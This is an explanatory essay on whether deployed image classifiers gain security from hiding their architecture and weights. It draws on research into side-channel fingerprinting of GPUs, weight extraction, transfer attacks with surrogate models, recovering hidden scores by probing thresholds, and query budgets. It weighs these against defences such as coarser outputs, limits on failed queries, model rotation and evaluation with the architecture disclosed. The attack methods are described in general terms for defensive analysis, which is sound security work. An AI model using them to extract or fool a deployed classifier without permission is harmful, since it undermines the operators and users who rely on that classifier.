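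Some services name the model in every response. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (Lutsai, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts scanned pages from Czech archaeological archives into 11 categories, such as photographs, drawings and printed tables. The documented example response contains the scores and the model name "google/vit-large-patch16-384 (v5.3)", which reveals the architecture family, network size, patch width and input size. The labels alone would have revealed much less, because Lutsai's image-only models, which include CNNs and ViTs, agreed with each other on more than 90% of unlabelled pages.

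Lutsai had no reason to hide the name, because the models are public and the system is meant to run on an archive's own computers. Users can also choose between several models and need to know which one produced a label. A service can tell them this without naming the design. For example, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a service that flags unsafe pictures, and the sample response in its *detect-moderation-labels* gives the model version as "3.0". An attacker can tell from this number when the model has changed, but not which design it uses.

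### What the hardware gives away

A classifier's architecture can also leak through the computer that runs it. A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as heat or a delay, that lets an observer infer what the computer is doing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys side-channel attacks on neural networks and groups them by what the attacker observes.

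Timing is informative because different layers take different amounts of time, and a deeper network usually takes longer overall. Power use rises and falls with the amount of arithmetic, so a recording of it can show where one layer ends and the next begins. Memory traffic gives more specific information because each layer reads its weights and input, then writes an output that the next layer reads. The amount of data indicates each layer's size, and the order of reads and writes indicates how the layers are connected.

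Such recordings should in principle help to tell a CNN from a ViT, because a standard ViT's layers all have the same shape and should produce a more regular pattern than a CNN's shrinking feature maps.

The attacker needs more access than an ordinary customer has. Some attacks require holding the device or placing a probe near it, which is realistic for a smart camera or a drone. Others require running a program on the same cloud machine as the classifier. Someone who only submits pictures over the internet can do neither, and can at most time the responses.

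*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) showed that a GPU's power use and temperature can identify transformers. The researchers ran eight public vision models from Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft and took about seven readings a second for two minutes. A small CNN trained on these recordings identified the company behind the model with an average accuracy of 84.75%. Always guessing Meta, which made three of the eight models, would have been right 37.5% of the time. For the three companies with more than one model, other networks always identified the correct number of attention heads. Among these eight models, the company and the number of heads together identify the exact model.

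The training and test recordings came from the same eight models, so this is a form of fingerprinting and does not show that the method can reveal an unfamiliar design. It also does not show that power use can distinguish CNNs from ViTs, because none of the eight was a pure CNN. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared a small CNN, whose power use was steady, with a transformer, whose power use rose in steps. But the transformer was a translation model, and the steps appeared as it produced the translation word by word, which an image classifier does not do.

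The attacker must be able to run a program on the same physical GPU but doesn't need administrator rights. Cloud providers can divide a GPU between customers, and the sensors still measure the whole chip. But the experiments may not have reproduced this arrangement. They used an NVIDIA A40, which does not support NVIDIA's hardware method of dividing a GPU, according to a comparison in Lutsai's thesis. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the sensor readings should be disabled for more sensitive uses.

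Chaudhuri and colleagues also attacked two Google ViTs using surrogates built with the inferred architecture. The success rates ranged from 83% to 99%, but they did not test a surrogate chosen without this information. Mahmood and colleagues found that attack images made using either of two ViT sizes fooled the other about 90% of the time. An attacker who had guessed "ViT" might therefore have done almost as well.

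### Weights are harder to extract than architectures

Side channels can reveal weights too, but with much more effort. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements of a device's power use. Recovering a key for AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten recordings. Making a working copy of an eight-layer CNN took 5,000, VGG-11 took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18.

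Rounding causes part of the difficulty. A layer adds up many products, and once the sum is large, a slightly different weight may give the same rounded result. The values in deeper layers also vary less from picture to picture, so the attacker has less to compare.

With noise similar to that in an earlier physical experiment, an attack using 12.24 million recordings recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of an EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% in the second. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering all of a network's exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open challenge. But an attacker may not need exact weights. In the noise-free simulation, adversarial examples made on a partial copy transferred better when the attacker had recovered more layers.

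### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the idea: "The enemy knows the system being used." Modern encryption follows this principle by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak, and queries should reveal nothing about it.

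Drawing new random numbers for each picture can meet both conditions. Adding the same random vector to every output does not, because the attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

An architecture also fails both conditions, because an attacker can identify a public model using a few hundred ordinary photographs, and replacing a model is slow. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a study of deployed systems with millions of users, explains why replacement is slow. Other programs often rely on a model's outputs following a particular distribution. If a system also stores past outputs, the operator may have to run the old model alongside the new one until enough new data exist. Weaknesses in a model can therefore persist long after someone discovers them.

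### The case for secrecy and the case against relying on it

Evtimov and colleagues also point out that publishing a network's architecture and weights allows strictly stronger attacks, because the attacker can compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from many queries. They found that designers of machine-learning systems prefer to hide how their systems work. Evtimov and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory and call for research into systems that stay secure when the details become public.

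Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue against using secrecy as the main protection. They accept that hiding a well-protected system can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it operates. But a flaw exists whether or not the public knows about it, and secrecy keeps away the outsiders who might report it. In computer security, companies now often pay outsiders to report flaws, and standards bodies publish proposed encryption methods so that anyone can try to break them.

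Hall and colleagues note that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage tests that would reveal weaknesses, and that computer security researchers still face legal threats over their findings. Companies often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Hall and colleagues reply that greater openness does not appear to have crippled the security industry. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which gives people some rights to information about automated decisions that affect them.

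These arguments support outside testing more than they support publishing the architecture. A researcher can test an image filter without knowing its design if the operator permits enough queries, but the design is of little use without permission to test. Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained model may reveal some of its training data, whereas an ordinary program's code is usually separate from the private data it handles. This is a reason to keep the weights private, but it does not apply to the architecture.

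The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Evtimov and colleagues advise designers to plan for attackers who know their defences, and Hall and colleagues do not demand that every detail be public. Kerckhoffs's principle requires operators to design a system as if the enemy knew how it worked, and they can do that without publishing anything.

### Secret architecture and secret weights

The claim that disclosure allows strictly stronger attacks applies to disclosing the architecture and weights together. To compute the target's gradients, an attacker needs both. An attacker with only the architecture still has to train or download a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers.

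In the photograph experiment by Oh and colleagues, hiding the series from an attacker with a mixed ensemble of surrogates lowered the attack's success rate by 4 points, and hiding the weights lowered it by another 13.8. Hiding the series would have a larger effect against an attacker limited to one surrogate, as the transfer rates between CNNs and ViTs show.

Attacks that aim to slow a system down show a similar gap. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, altered pictures to maximize unnecessary computation in systems made of several models. With full access, the attack increased computation by up to 2,407 times. The increase was at most 58 times when the attacker knew how the models were connected and could query each one, but was given neither their weights nor their architectures. Because both were withheld, the comparison does not isolate the value of the weights.

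Whether the weights are public matters more than whether the architecture is. If an operator uses an unmodified public checkpoint, anyone who learns its name can get the weights. An operator that fine-tunes the checkpoint on private data has its own weights, but attacks on the public version may still work against the fine-tuned model. If an operator trains a well-known design from scratch, the weights stay private even if the design becomes known.

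### How large a secret is an architecture?

The size of a secret can be expressed in bits. If the attacker considers $N$ possibilities and gives possibility $i$ the probability $p_i$, their uncertainty is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log_2 p_i\le\log_2 N$$

The maximum, $\log_2 N$, applies when all possibilities are equally likely. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities.

| What the attacker does not know | Possibilities | Bits at most |
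|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is a CNN or a ViT | 2 | 1 |
| Which of the 35 models collected by Maho and colleagues it is | 35 | 5.1 |
| Which of those models or their variants it is | 1,081 | 10.1 |
| Which combination of attributes a digit classifier has in the kennen experiments | 18,144 | 14.1 |
| A common type of cryptographic key | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 128 |

The uncertainty is often smaller. If nine targets in ten are ViTs, the uncertainty about whether a target is a CNN or a ViT is only 0.47 bits. A longer list of candidate models adds little, since even a million equally likely models would give about 20 bits.

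Trying every 128-bit key at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years. By comparison, an attacker can run all 1,081 models and variants on their own computer and then find the target's lineage in at most five queries, if the target is one of them.

A secret architecture protects less than a key with the same number of bits would. A key with one wrong bit is useless, but a surrogate with the wrong architecture often works. An attacker can also discover a network's attributes one at a time and benefit from each.

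The calculation assumes that the target is on the attacker's list. If a company designs its own network, the number of possibilities is much larger and fingerprinting may fail. Even then, the attacker can use a mixed ensemble of surrogates, so the attack may still work.

Weights contain far more information. The small MobileNet on Hugging Face has 2.55 million of them, or about 41 million bits at 16 bits per weight. But this number exaggerates their value as a secret, since many different sets of weights behave almost identically and an approximate copy can be enough. Weights also fail the test that queries should reveal nothing, because attackers can train copies on a model's answers. Keeping weights secret makes attacks harder, which is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't protect a model the way a key would.

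### Returning less detailed outputs

An operator can return less information with each answer. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns about scores that appear in responses or logs but that the system does not need. Returning only the top label hinders attribute prediction, as the kennen experiments showed, but does little against fingerprinting. It also makes query attacks harder, because the attacker cannot see whether a small change has lowered the score.

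Withholding scores also deprives honest users of information. Lutsai's system marked a page as ambiguous if the average score for its best category was below 0.9, which applied to about 200,000 of the 1.28 million pages in two archives, or 16%. Without scores, archivists would not know which pages to check. Customers of Amazon's moderation service also use scores to decide which pictures to block or send for human review.

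A service could hide its confidence scores but let customers set the minimum score for a label. Amazon already offers this setting, though it also returns the scores. This would serve many customers, but someone could still work out a hidden score by sending the same picture with different thresholds. If the threshold can take any value from 0 to 100, each query can halve the range of possible scores, so ten queries would determine the score to within 0.1 points. Offering only a few fixed settings, such as "strict" and "lenient", would reveal less.

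An operator should probably start by removing information that few customers use, such as the architecture's name or scores for hundreds of unlikely labels. A plain version number is worth keeping, because customers need to know when the model changes.

### Limiting queries

A query limit does little to keep the architecture secret, because identification takes few queries, but it is more useful against later stages of an attack. Suppose a service accepts 1,000 pictures a day from each account. An attacker could identify a known model on the first day with 500 queries. The ECLIPSE attack, which takes a median of 8,125 queries, would last more than eight days, and copying a model with 50,000 queries would take 50 days. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, so the operator would also have to look for similar pictures from different accounts.

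The same limit would make the service useless for large archives. The Prague collection that Lutsai classified has about 651,000 pages, which would take nearly two years to process. Operators can give verified customers a higher limit, but that makes those accounts more valuable to attackers.

Limiting failed attempts may inconvenience customers less than limiting all queries. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the model's architecture, weights and configuration. They suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This could work even when the architecture is public. The system may mistake a customer with unusual pictures for an attacker, so a temporary delay or a human review may be better than a permanent block.

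### Changing models

An operator can also change models regularly. If it chooses among four models with equal probability, the attacker's uncertainty increases by at most two bits. The attacker may have to identify the model again after each change, and some earlier adversarial examples will stop working. Others will still transfer to the new model, especially if the operator trained it in a similar way.

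Changing models creates work for customers. When Amazon moved its moderation service from version 6.1 to version 7, AWS told existing video customers to review the new labels and confidence scores and adjust their programs if necessary. They could stay on the old version until 13 May 2024, or until 10 June if they asked for an extension. A service that changed its model every week could not give customers that much time.

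Frequently switching models can also make answers inconsistent. Lutsai found that the CLIP-based models agreed with any other model on fewer than 65% of unlabelled pages, and the archives' staff considered their answers harder to trust. Models that agree more closely would cause fewer complaints, but if they also share weaknesses, switching between them would give less protection.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend keeping the classifier and changing the defences around it, such as filters that reject suspicious inputs. The operator can update these defences quickly without changing the outputs that other programs depend on. Changing the model regularly makes more sense for an operator who already has to retrain often, for instance because the pictures users upload keep changing.

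### Measuring robustness with the architecture disclosed

A defence can appear strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this difference obscurity:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ under the worst change to each picture within the limit, and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ is the average loss under a particular attack $f$. High obscurity means that many successful changes exist but the attack fails to find them.

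Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of two published defences: PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10, and a denoising defence fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet. The attacks did not substantially reduce the accuracy of adversarial training, which was 47% in its original evaluation.

Hiding the architecture can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the 2021 measurements, adversarial examples made on ResNet-152 fooled ViT-L-16 22.1% of the time, while those made on ViT-B-16 fooled it 89.1% of the time. An operator who tested ViT-L-16 only with the ResNet would conclude that attacks fail on about 78% of pictures. If the attacker used ViT-B-16 as the surrogate instead, they would fail on only about 11%, so 67 points of the apparent robustness depend on the attacker choosing the wrong surrogate.

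An operator should therefore test its model against attackers who know the architecture, and report separately the results for attackers who also have the weights. The tests in which the attacker lacks the weights should include surrogate models of the same design, trained in a similar way, and the strongest current transfer and query attacks. If the operator uses a public checkpoint, these tests are not enough, because anyone who identifies the checkpoint can download the weights.

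Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies, in principle, robustness against one who knows less. But a white-box test can overstate robustness if the defence disrupts the gradients the attack relies on. Query attacks and attacks computed on surrogate models can expose this problem, so they belong in the evaluation even when the tester has the weights.
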